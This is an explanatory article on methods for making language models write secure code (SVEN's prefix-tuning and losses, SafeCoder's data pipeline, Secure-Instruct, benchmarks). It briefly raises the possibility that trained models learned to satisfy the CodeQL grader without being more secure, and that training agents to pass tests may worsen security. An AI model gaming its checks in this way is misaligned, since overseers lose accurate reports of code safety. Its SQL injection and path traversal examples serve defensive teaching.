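# Training and prompting language models to write secure code: how SVEN, SafeCoder and prompt optimisation work and what they assume

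## Why do language models write insecure code, and where can a method intervene?

Research on secure code generation tries to get large language models to write programs without security flaws. A language model generates code by continuing text, and the result often compiles, runs and does what the programmer asked. It may still contain a security flaw, such as one that lets a stranger read the whole customer database. Three published families of methods try to reduce such flaws, each by acting on a different part of the generating process. SVEN places a short learned sequence of vectors in front of the model's input. SafeCoder mixes security examples into the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. PromSec leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no flaws in the output.

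### How a model writes a program

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in code, items such as a bracket or a run of spaces. Given a prompt, such as a half-finished file or a description in English, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the software pick the most likely token more often. Models that reason before they answer work the same way, but they generate the reasoning as extra tokens before the code.

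He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, the paper that introduced SVEN, write the probability of a whole program **x** as a product over its tokens:

$$P(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} P(x_t \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{<t}$ denotes the hidden states, the internal vectors the model has computed from everything before that position.

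The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which developers set by training. They feed the model existing text and adjust the weights so as to lower the negative log-likelihood loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|\mathbf{x}|} \log P(x_t \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t})$$

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of whatever the training text contains, whether or not the program is safe.

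Take a program that looks up a user by email address. Public code contains both of these versions:

```python
# joins strings: the input becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# parameterised query: the input travels separately
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

In the version that joins strings, whoever supplies the address can write commands into it. The input `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation and adds a condition that is true for every row, so the query returns the entire table. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database commands. The database treats any input to the parameterised query as data. Both versions pass a test that uses an ordinary email address.

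Suppose that 40 out of every 100 training programs that reach this point join strings. The loss over those programs is lowest when the model gives the flawed version a probability of 0.4, so better training on the same data brings the model closer to 0.4, not to zero. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), an early study of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, makes the general point that such a model produces the most likely completion, which need not be the best by any other standard.

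The most likely completion also depends on the nearby code. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot one database task in 17 variants. In the unchanged version, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. Adding another function with a safe query to the same file reduced this to 0 of 18, while adding one with a vulnerable query raised it to 17 of 18. When they instead put "in a secure manner" at the start of the comment describing the task, 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable, more than in the unchanged version.

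Later studies fit this picture of imitation. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a 2026 systematic review, cites an experiment in which Asare and colleagues recreated for Copilot the situations in which human developers had introduced a vulnerability into C or C++ code. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the eventual fix, though less consistently than a human developer would. Current models do something similar. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had security experts audit 120 failed attempts by six leading models, and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often rewrote the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

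Imitation explains only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues sorted their tasks by the kind of defence each one needs. About 34% of attempts both worked and were secure when the defence was a local check, such as testing that an index lies inside an array, but fewer than 1% did when the program had to withhold sensitive data. A careful programmer adds bounds checks out of habit, but needs a policy to know which data a response may reveal, and the task descriptions left this policy out. Wu and colleagues also suspect that training agents to pass tests contributes to the problem. If they are right about the missing policy, shifting token probabilities towards safer code should help more with bounds checks than with data exposure.

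The library a model uses also affects how secure its code is. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared how models verify signed login tokens in several languages. Of the Go programs that worked, 73% were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python programs that worked. The Python library won't decode a token unless the programmer names the signing algorithm, so the safe version is nearly the only one that runs.

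### Naming a flaw and finding it

Nearly all researchers classify such mistakes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry describes a type of mistake, not a specific vulnerability in one product. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, and CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's input without neutralising any script inside it. The catalogue has several hundred entries, arranged as a tree from abstract to specific, so one faulty line can fall under several of them. MITRE also publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and most of the studies choose which weaknesses to target from it.

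To find weaknesses automatically, researchers mostly use a static analyser, a program that searches source code for known flaw patterns without running it. They usually choose GitHub's CodeQL, which lets a user write a separate query for each weakness. For example, one query looks for CWE-476, null pointer dereference. In C, a request for memory returns an empty ("null") pointer when it fails, and a program that uses the pointer without checking it can crash. The query selects every place where the program uses a pointer that may be null. An analyser can only find the kinds of flaw that somebody has written a rule for, and analysers do miss flaws. The alternative is dynamic testing, which means running the program, attacking it and checking whether the attack works. This takes more work because somebody has to write an attack for each task.

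### The scenario test and its two scores

The standard way to test a model for security comes from Pearce and colleagues. They wrote 54 short, incomplete programs in C and Python, three for each of 18 weaknesses on MITRE's list. Each program stops where a naive continuation could introduce the weakness, and the code before that point does not contain it. Copilot generated up to 25 completions for each program. The researchers discarded duplicates and completed programs that would not compile, then ran CodeQL on the rest, using only the query for the targeted weakness. Where no query suited, they judged the code by hand.

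That left 1,084 valid programs, of which 477 (44%) were vulnerable. The rate was 50% for C programs and 38% for Python programs. In 24 of the 54 scenarios, Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable. Including the database variants and a further set in Verilog, a hardware design language, the study covered 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

The 40% figure is out of date, since it describes a preview version of Copilot from August 2021. It also does not measure how much of Copilot's everyday output was flawed, because the scenarios were chosen to make mistakes likely. Later studies reused the protocol, so their results share two of its properties. Each scenario tests for one flaw, so a program with a different flaw counts as secure. Pearce and colleagues also did not check whether the code did what the prompt asked, so a completion that updated a record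 instead of deleting it could count as secure.

To evaluate SVEN, He and Vechev adapted the protocol. They rewrote the prompts for models that only continue text from left to right, dropped the scenarios that needed human judgement, and repeated every run ten times with different random seeds. Their score is the security rate, the share of valid programs in which the analyser finds no instance of the target weakness. If a model writes 25 completions for one scenario, 5 are duplicates or fail to compile, and CodeQL flags 6 of the remaining 20, the security rate is 14/20, or 70%. The rate ignores the discarded programs and counts an empty function as secure if it compiles. Before any hardening, CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, had a security rate of 59.1%, roughly the same as Copilot's earlier result.

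For the other half of the question, whether the code works, the usual score is pass@k: the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* generated programs passes all unit tests. Testing exactly *k* programs gives a noisy answer, so researchers generate a larger number *n* per task, count the *c* that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn from the *n* all fail. With 10 programs of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. A programmer who takes the first suggestion lives with pass@1, while pass@50 tells whether the model can solve the task at all.

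He and Vechev measured pass@k on HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises, but measured the security rate on the scenarios, so the two numbers come from different programs.

### How often current models write vulnerable code

Newer benchmarks run functional tests and attacks on the same program. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models this way, with each model writing 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, or 380,800 programs in all. The tasks ask for single functions in five languages, and the prompts do not mention security. Among the newest flagship models, the share of single attempts that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All seven model families had become safer than they were two versions earlier, but all still produced working programs that failed the security test. Some weaknesses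 had barely become less common. For example, almost every model still writes outside input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

Wu and colleagues, in the same month, found much worse results. They tested coding agents, models that edit files and run the code themselves, on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents produced working code on between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks.

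Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. On Wu and colleagues' tasks, it wrote working code 89.1% of the time and code that was both working and secure 24.7% of the time, so 64% of its attempts worked but were vulnerable, compared with 13% in the other study. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. The single functions in the other study average ten lines, while the smallest tasks in Wu and colleagues' set average 155. Wu and colleagues' tasks also come from real projects, and the selection favoured vulnerabilities with large, complicated fixes. The rate at which a model writes vulnerable code depends on the set of tasks.

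The most quoted figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells security software. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models and four years, with no improvement over time. The best of the eleven models in its latest round, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. The flat average does not necessarily contradict Santos de Moura and colleagues, because an average over a changing set of models can stay flat while each model family improves. The preprint *Specification Before Generation* (2026) notes that Veracode's prompts contain no security instructions, so the figure measures what models do by default.

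Asking for secure code helps current models, though it didn't help the Copilot of 2021. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the agents and by one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even so, the best of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached only 46%. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) told leading models which weaknesses to avoid. On 250 harmless-looking coding prompts, the output still contained a detectable vulnerability 23% of the time on average.

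### Three places to intervene

A language model computes hidden states from its weights and the text so far, then uses them to compute the probability of the next token. A method can change the initial hidden states, the weights, or the text.

SVEN uses prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors as hidden states before the first token of the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training these vectors requires tracing how each of their numbers affects the loss through every layer of the model, and using them requires inserting vectors that correspond to no text. Both steps need white-box access, the ability to read and train the model's internals. SafeCoder also needs white-box access because it changes the weights, but the resulting model runs without added vectors.

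PromSec changes the text. It needs only black-box access, meaning that it sends the model prompts and reads the replies, plus an analyser to judge them. The difference decides who can use a method. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, compared four methods on several open models and two commercial ones, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. On the commercial models they could run only PromSec, because OpenAI does not give customers the access that the other methods require. (Their overview lists SVEN among the methods that update weights, which He and Vechev's own description contradicts, but the access it needs is the same either way.)

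The fourth method in that comparison, CodeGuard+, favours tokens that lead to secure code during sampling, which requires control over the sampling but no training. In 2023, GitHub began to intervene after sampling, by blocking certain insecure patterns in Copilot's suggestions.

The three families also differ in where their knowledge of security comes from. PromSec can run its analyser on each new program the model writes, whereas SVEN and SafeCoder have to learn beforehand from programs with and without vulnerabilities.

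## Where do the secure and vulnerable training examples come from?

SVEN and SafeCoder learn mainly from past security fixes on GitHub. Each recorded change to a project, called a commit, preserves the code before and after the change and a short message from the developer. When a commit fixes a vulnerability, the old and new versions of a function form a fix pair. Researchers label the old version vulnerable and the new one secure.

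The two versions do the same job, so the difference between them should be what made the old one unsafe. For SVEN, He and Vechev therefore assume that the code a fix changes determines whether the whole program is secure, and that the unchanged code is neutral. This lets them train for security on the changed tokens only, and train the model to keep its original behaviour on the rest.

### From a fix to a mask

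He and Vechev's example is a fix for cross-site scripting in a Python function that prepares stored text for a web page. One line changes:

```python
content = await self.content                      # before
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)   # after
```

Before the fix, any script in that text goes into the page unaltered. The fix calls `markupsafe.escape`, which replaces characters such as `<` with harmless codes, so the browser displays the script as text.

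To mark the tokens that matter, He and Vechev compute a diff, a comparison that lists what a commit added and removed. From the diff they build a mask, a list with a one for every token in a changed region and a zero for every other token. They tried three levels of detail, which mark different parts of this pair:

| Level | Ones in the vulnerable version | Ones in the secure version |
|---|---|---|
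| Program | every token | every token |
| Line | the whole old line | the whole new line |
| Character | none | `markupsafe.escape(` and the closing bracket |

Character-level masks are the most precise, but this fix only adds characters, so the mask of the vulnerable version is all zeros and the model learns nothing from that version about what to avoid. The same happens with many other fixes, because they consist of adding a missing check. He and Vechev therefore mask secure programs by character and vulnerable programs by line. The line mask also treats harmless tokens, such as `content =`, as part of the flaw, but in their test on CodeGen this mix still performed better than using any single level for both versions. Program-level masks, which don't distinguish changed code from unchanged code, did worst.

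*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SafeCoder, compares the two versions of each program token by token and uses masks to mark the tokens that changed. In one pair, the fix raises the length of an encryption key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, so the masks cover little more than that number. On average, about 9% of the tokens in the programs lie in changed code. Training without masks lowered the security rate from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B, a small coding model, and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2, a small general-purpose one. If a fix only adds tokens, like the call to `markupsafe.escape`, a token-by-token comparison would again leave the vulnerable version with an empty mask.

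### Choosing fixes by hand

A mask marks all the code a commit changed as relevant to security, so it is misleading when the commit also includes unrelated changes. To build SVEN's training set, He and Vechev started from three existing collections of fixes. CrossVul and Big-Vul contain mostly C and C++ code and draw on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public record of specific vulnerabilities in specific products. VUDENC comes from a search of GitHub for Python commits.

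Many of these commits were unusable. Some were not security fixes. VUDENC selects commits by keywords in their messages, and it listed one as a fix for path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor read files outside the permitted folder. The message contained "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a directory name. Other commits mixed a real fix with unrelated tidying. One in the malware scanner YARA also reworked how the program tests for word characters. Other real fixes make sense in only one project. For example, the network tool tcpdump prevents an out-of-bounds read by calling its own macro, `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`, which other projects don't have.

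He and Vechev removed all of these by hand because they saw no reliable way to detect them automatically. That left 803 pairs, or 1,606 functions, covering nine weaknesses. The functions are split between Python (760) and C or C++ (846). He and Vechev kept a weakness only if it was on MITRE's top-25 list, had more than 40 usable fixes and allowed automatic grading. The pairs are spread unevenly across weaknesses, with 204 for SQL injection, all in Python, and 43 for integer overflow, all in C or C++. Only three of the nine weaknesses appear in both Python and C or C++.

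To test whether manual curation improved the results, the researchers also trained SVEN on all 15,207 pairs of programs changed by the original commits. This set was about 19 times as large as the curated one, which it included. Training took about 19 times as long, and the resulting model's code was less secure and less likely to work. They tested only one model and kept the settings chosen for the small set, so a large, messy set might still do better with other settings. The test also doesn't show which of the three problems with the commits does the most harm.

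### Training on thousands of unsorted fixes

Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, used a larger set of examples and a simpler method. They combined three collections, including Big-Vul, into a set of 4,900 commits that fix vulnerabilities in 580 C and C++ projects, apparently without inspecting each commit by hand. They then fine-tuned CodeGen2 and CodeLlama, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, on the fixed code, without vulnerable versions or masks. To test the models, they wrote or adapted 52 scenarios, half in C and half in C++, collected 30 completions for each and graded them with CodeQL.

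Training on whole files hardly helped. In C, the security rate rose from 56.0% to 58.8% for CodeGen2 and from 60.4% to 60.7% for CodeLlama. Li and colleagues then split the same commits into smaller pieces: the functions that contained a changed line, the nearest block of code around it, or the changed lines alone. Training on blocks worked best in C, where CodeGen2 reached 62.4%. Training on functions worked best in C++, where CodeLlama rose from 59.7% to 65.1%. Training on changed lines alone often worked less well, and lowered CodeLlama's rate in C to 56.3%.

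Whole files seem to include too much code unrelated to the fix, while the changed lines alone leave out the context that makes the fix necessary. A mask avoids this choice because the model gets the whole function as context but learns about security only from the changed part.

The gain in C++ is smaller than it looks because the security rate ignores programs that don't compile. After training on functions, only 67.6% of CodeLlama's C++ programs compiled, down from 82.4%. The security rate rose even though the number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343 out of 780. When Li and colleagues examined scenarios with many invalid programs, the most common error was an undeclared name. One likely cause is that the models had learned names that exist only in the training projects, like tcpdump's macro. The gain in C is more convincing because CodeGen2 wrote more secure programs, 444 instead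 of 403. But this was the largest of 16 differences Li and colleagues measured in C, so luck probably contributed.

Adding more fixes for a single weakness did not reliably help either. Li and colleagues trained on 100 to 507 commits for CWE-119, which covers reads and writes outside a memory buffer. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, CodeGen2's security rate in C rose from 62.5% with 100 commits to 79.2% with all 507, but in C++ it fell from 81.2% to 62.5%. Each of these figures is based on fewer than 90 valid programs.

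The journal version, published in *Empirical Software Engineering* in July 2026, covers four models and adds full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Its conclusion is almost the same, with security improving by at most 6.4 percentage points in C and 5.0 in C++. He and Vechev report a gain about five times as large for SVEN, using a sixth as many fixes. They also used masks, vulnerable examples, a different training method and different models, so the larger gain can't be attributed to careful selection alone.

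### Choosing fixes by machine

Reading commits by hand is slow, so He and Vechev suggested in 2023 using an analyser such as CodeQL to find fixes. He and colleagues did this for SafeCoder, starting from more than 145 million commits in public GitHub projects.

Running CodeQL on that many commits would take far too much computation, so they first applied two quick filters. They kept a commit if its message matched a keyword list for one of the chosen weaknesses and it changed at most 40 lines in at most two files. Larger commits are more likely to contain new features or tidying. About 150,000 commits remained.

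Next, He and colleagues ran CodeQL on the whole project before and after each commit. This worked for 25,000 commits and failed for the rest, mostly because CodeQL couldn't find libraries the project needed. They counted a commit as a fix if CodeQL reported at least one instance of a weakness before it and none after it. Only 4.9% of the analysed commits met this condition, which gave 1,211 samples. They then extracted the functions each commit changed and asked GPT-4 to write a short instruction describing what both versions do, without mentioning security. SafeCoder needs this text because it trains models that follow instructions.

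Two weaknesses dominated the examples SafeCoder collected from GitHub, so it removed some examples of the most common combinations of weakness and language. It also removed a few samples where CodeQL had probably made a mistake, and added ten examples of null pointer dereference because the ones from GitHub were too alike. The final set has 465 pairs covering 23 weaknesses and six languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby, C/C++, Go and Java). Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brings the total to 1,268 pairs and 25 weaknesses.

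The automatically collected part of the set covers many weaknesses but has few examples of most. Cross-site scripting has 76 pairs, while CWE-732, which covers wrongly set file permissions, has one. Java has 26 pairs in total. The size filter also removes flaws that take a large change to repair, the kind Wu and colleagues favoured when they built their benchmark. Because CodeQL checked each weakness separately, a commit that removed an SQL injection but left a path traversal in the same code would still count as a fix.

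Even so, the extra pairs made a large difference. StarCoder-1B had a security rate of 74.1% when trained with SVEN's data alone and 92.1% when the extra pairs were added. For Phi-2, the rates were 69.2% and 90.9%. However, most of the test scenarios were written to match the new data, with at least one for each combination of weakness and language in it. The models trained without that data did badly on the weaknesses that SVEN's set lacks. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that a model needs examples of a weakness to avoid it, and it provides little evidence about whether machine-selected pairs are as good as hand-selected ones.

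### When the same analyser labels and grades

SafeCoder uses CodeQL both to select the pairs in its automatic set and to evaluate the programs that the trained model writes. He et al. also adapted 42 of their 60 test scenarios from examples in CodeQL's own repository, though they describe these as sufficiently different from the training data.

Using CodeQL both to label the training data and to score the model can hide errors. Suppose a developer tries to stop path traversal by deleting every `../` from a file name. An attacker can type `....//` instead, which becomes `../` after the deletion. If CodeQL's query accepted the deletion as a valid defence, the pipeline would label the new version secure, the model would learn to write the same deletion, and CodeQL would rate the model's code as secure. The security rate would rise while the programs stayed open to attack. If CodeQL has no query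 for a flaw, that flaw will be missing from both the training data and the score.

While preparing SVEN's evaluation, He and Vechev found errors in two of CodeQL's official queries, one that missed a real flaw and one that raised a false alarm. Such errors affect SVEN's training data less because people chose its pairs, although they chose only weaknesses that software could grade. SafeCoder's training set has the same protection for the pairs it took from SVEN, but mostly lacks it for the other 465.

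CodeQL's scores alone cannot show how much this inflates SafeCoder's results. Measuring that requires a test with a different way of detecting vulnerabilities, and the best comparison comes from work on synthetic training data.

### Having other models write the examples

Real fixes are scarce, so some researchers generate their own pairs. Chae and colleagues (2025) took 37,540 C programs from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest answers, and automatically repaired seven types of vulnerability in them. After training small prefixes or prompts on these pairs, they counted 36 secure programs from StarCoder2-3B on a security benchmark, up from 20.

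Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure-Instruct*, did without existing programs. The same group had earlier trained on the 4,900 real fixes. This time they gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet MITRE's descriptions of 44 weaknesses and had them write examples in up to six languages. They built two sets:

- **Pairs.** The models wrote 1,560 programs that were meant to be vulnerable. CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube, agreed on the flaw in 475 of them. The models then wrote five fixes for each, and the analysers checked these too. This left 856 pairs covering 25 weaknesses.
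- **Secure programs only.** The models wrote secure code directly, and Li and colleagues kept 15,600 programs in which neither analyser found a vulnerability.

Generating the secure programs cost about $224. The 856 pairs share at most 475 vulnerable programs, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Some of the fixes may also be insecure. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, found that such repairs often introduce new weaknesses elsewhere in the same code. A check for only the original flaw would miss these, and the model would be trained on them as secure code.

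Li and colleagues trained four models and tested them on two benchmarks. They built the first, CWEBench, which has 93 scenarios and uses CodeQL for grading. The second, CWEval, has 119 tasks and runs one set of tests to check that the program works and another to check that it is secure, without using an analyser. The table shows results for the two models that SafeCoder's developers had also trained and released. The CWEval figure is the share of tasks for which a single attempt passed both sets of tests.

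| Training | CodeLlama-7B, CWEBench | CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | Mistral-7B, CWEBench | Mistral-7B, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.6% | 8.9% | 51.5% | 12.5% |
| SafeCoder | 60.6% | 7.1% | 60.4% | 11.5% |
| Secure-Instruct, pairs | 64.4% | 22.9% | 61.3% | 17.9% |
| Secure-Instruct, secure only | 69.8% | 22.9% | 66.4% | 18.3% |

The 2026 conference version reports that the larger Secure-Instruct set beats SafeCoder on CWEBench by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The 2025 paper gives the same lead as a relative gain of 12.6%. Part of the lead probably comes from coverage, because Secure-Instruct's training data and CWEBench both cover 44 weaknesses, apparently the same ones, while SafeCoder's data covers 25. CodeQL also helped select Secure-Instruct's data, so these scores have the same circularity as SafeCoder's. However, Li and colleagues checked 291 programs that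 CodeQL had passed and judged them all secure.

SafeCoder improves both models by 9 to 13 points when their code is checked with CodeQL, but on CWEval, which uses tests instead, both score slightly below the same models without SafeCoder training. We would expect this if the models had partly learned to satisfy CodeQL, but it doesn't prove that they did. CWEval also has different tasks and requires programs to work, so a loss of general coding skill on these tasks could have the same effect.

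Secure-Instruct also outperformed SafeCoder on CWEval, by 15.8 points for CodeLlama and 6.8 for Mistral. It made little difference for the other two models. The share of tasks solved securely stayed near 7.5% for CodeGen2 and rose from 6.1% to 7.4% for StarCoder-1B. Training on the pairs also lowered pass@1 on HumanEval, from 15.3% to 8.1% for CodeGen2 and from 11.7% to 6.7% for StarCoder-1B.

Li and colleagues also trained on 865 of the secure-only programs, about as many as there are pairs. Training on the two sets then gave similar results on CWEBench, with differences of less than three points in either direction. This suggests that synthetic data doesn't need vulnerable examples. But when He and colleagues trained on mostly real fixes, leaving out the penalty on vulnerable code lowered the security rate by 5 points for StarCoder-1B and 11 for Phi-2. The two experiments differ in more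 than the data, because Li and colleagues also changed the training method, using ordinary instruction tuning for the secure-only set and SafeCoder's method for the pairs.

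## How does SVEN steer a model without changing its weights?

SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only the short prefix of vectors in front of the prompt, because adjusting all the weights on only 803 fix pairs could easily damage what the model already does well. The largest model He and Vechev applied SVEN to has more than six billion weights.

### How a prefix acts on the text after it

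Prefix-tuning, which predates SVEN, adapts one language model to many tasks without storing a full copy of the model for each (Li and Liang, 2021). It relies on the fact that context alone can steer a model. For example, putting "Barack" before a gap makes the model much more likely to fill it with "Obama". Finding the best words to steer a model through a whole task is hard because words are discrete, so a search can't move gradually from one to another. Prefix-tuning uses vectors instead, which ordinary training can optimise in small steps.

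The vectors take effect through attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text. In each attention layer, the model stores two vectors for every position: a key and a value. To process position $i$, it compares that position with the keys of all positions up to $i$ and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

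$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the value at position $j$. The hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ consists of the key and value for position $i$ at every layer.

Normally the model computes each hidden state from a token and the hidden states before it. Prefix-tuning puts $N$ extra positions in front of the text and takes their hidden states from a trained table $P$:

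$$\mathbf{h}_i = \begin{cases} P_i & \text{if position } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \mathrm{LM}(x_i, \mathbf{h}_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every later position attends partly to the prefix, so the learned values enter the attention average in every layer, both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates code.

Li and Liang tested this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which had to describe tables of facts in English. Their prefix contained about 250,000 numbers, compared with 345 million in the model, and worked about as well as retraining all the weights. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefix-tuning did better than full fine-tuning on average. Supplying vectors to every layer also mattered. When Li and Liang trained ten vectors at the input only and let the model compute the layers above, the score on one table task fell from 69.7 to 62.2.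 (The score, BLEU, measures overlap with reference texts written by people.)

He and Vechev adopted the full version for SVEN. They chose the number of vectors to keep the prefix near 0.1% of the model's parameters, which gave 5 vectors for the CodeGen model with 350 million parameters, 8 for the 2.7 billion model and 12 for the 6.1 billion model. Training took half an hour for the smallest model and two and a half hours for the largest. The same vectors precede every prompt. He and Vechev suggest that a prefix that depended on the prompt might be more accurate.

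### Three losses

SVEN's training uses separate losses for changed and unchanged code. The mask value $m_t$ determines which losses apply to token $x_t$. It is 1 in changed code and 0 elsewhere.

On the changed code, SVEN uses the language modelling loss from ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P(x_t \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t}, c)$$

The label $c$ indicates which prefix is in place. Training needs two of them, because SVEN also learns from a comparison: one prefix learns to produce the secure versions of the code, and an opposite prefix provides the contrast. The contrast loss compares the probabilities that the two prefixes give the same token:

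$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

where $\neg c$ stands for the prefix that doesn't match the training program.

In the fix that adds `markupsafe.escape`, the next token in the secure version might be `escape`. If the model gives this token a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the opposite prefix (invented figures), the language modelling loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and the contrast loss is −log(0.6/(0.6 + 0.2)), or 0.29.

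Changing the invented numbers shows why SVEN needs both losses. If the secure and vulnerable prefixes gave `escape` probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the ratio would be the same, so the contrast loss would stay at 0.29 even though the model would rarely write `escape`. The language modelling loss would rise to 2.81 and push the probability up. If both prefixes gave `escape` a probability of 0.6, the language modelling loss would stay at 0.51, but the contrast loss would rise to 0.69 because the two prefixes would no longer differ on that token. The contrast loss also pushes the secure prefix away from the tokens in the flawed lines of vulnerable programs. Without it, the secure prefix would learn only from secure code.

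On the unchanged code, SVEN compares the model's predictions with and without the prefix:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{t} (1 - m_t)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(x \mid \mathbf{h}_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions over the next token are identical, and grows as they move apart. For example, if only two tokens are possible and the prefix changes their probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.09. The training program only supplies the context for this calculation, so the loss is lowest when the prefix leaves the base model's prediction unchanged, even if that prediction was wrong.

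The total is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

He and Vechev set $w_{\text{CT}}$ to 4 for all models, and $w_{\text{KL}}$ to 1.6 for the two smaller CodeGen models and 2.0 for the largest. With a contrast weight of 4, the token `escape` from the first example adds 0.51 + 4 × 0.29, or about 1.66, to the total. During training, gradient descent changes only the numbers in the prefixes.

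### The main security test

He and Vechev tested SVEN on 18 scenarios, two for each of the nine weaknesses in its training data, and set aside six more for development. They ran the test ten times, each time sampling 25 completions per scenario at a temperature of 0.4. The security rate of the three CodeGen models was about 60% without SVEN and above 85% with it. The 2.7-billion-parameter model improved most, from 59.1% to 92.3%.

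SVEN raised the 2.7B model's security rate because the model wrote more secure programs, whereas the earlier results for CodeLlama in C++ showed that a rate can also rise because insecure programs stop compiling. He and Vechev's counts add up to about 351 valid programs per run without SVEN and 358 with it, out of 450 completions. The number of secure programs rose from 205 to 329.

The overall rate gives every scenario equal weight, and the gains are uneven. These are eight of the 18 scenarios, with rates calculated from the same counts:

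| Task | Weakness | Base model | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a directory with `ls` | Command injection | 22% | 100% |
| Call a command to get user information | Command injection | 8% | 94% |
| Greet a user on a web page | Cross-site scripting | 28% | 100% |
| Set up a web template engine | Cross-site scripting | 13% | 98% |
| Allocate and set a new structure | Null pointer dereference | 0% | 48% |
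| Copy keyboard input to a new buffer | Null pointer dereference | 29% | 93% |
| Convert decimal numbers to text | Out-of-bounds write | 34% | 79% |
| Save data to a buffer and a file | Use after free | 91% | 80% |

More than half of the overall gain comes from the four scenarios on command injection (where user input reaches the operating system as part of a command) and cross-site scripting. Six of the 18 scenarios had little room for improvement because the base model was already above 90%.

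Some of the changes are small additions to the code. For one prompt, the model has to write code that gets an element from a three-item array if the index the user enters is in bounds. The base model often writes only `if (i < 3)`, which lets a negative index through. With SVEN, the model almost always writes `if (i < 3 && i >= 0)`. In a path traversal scenario, the base model often builds the file path with `os.path.join`, which doesn't stop a visitor from reaching files outside the permitted folder. With SVEN, it nearly always uses `safe_join`, which raises an error if the path leads outside that folder.

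Only one scenario got worse, by 11.3 percentage points, and He and Vechev don't explain why. It involves use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The drop disappears at a temperature of 0.1, where every scenario reaches a security rate of 100% except one on null pointers and one on out-of-bounds writes. So the secure version seems to have been the most likely completion, with insecure ones appearing when sampling was more random. Lower temperatures generally made the code more secure with SVEN, but had little effect on the base model's overall rate.

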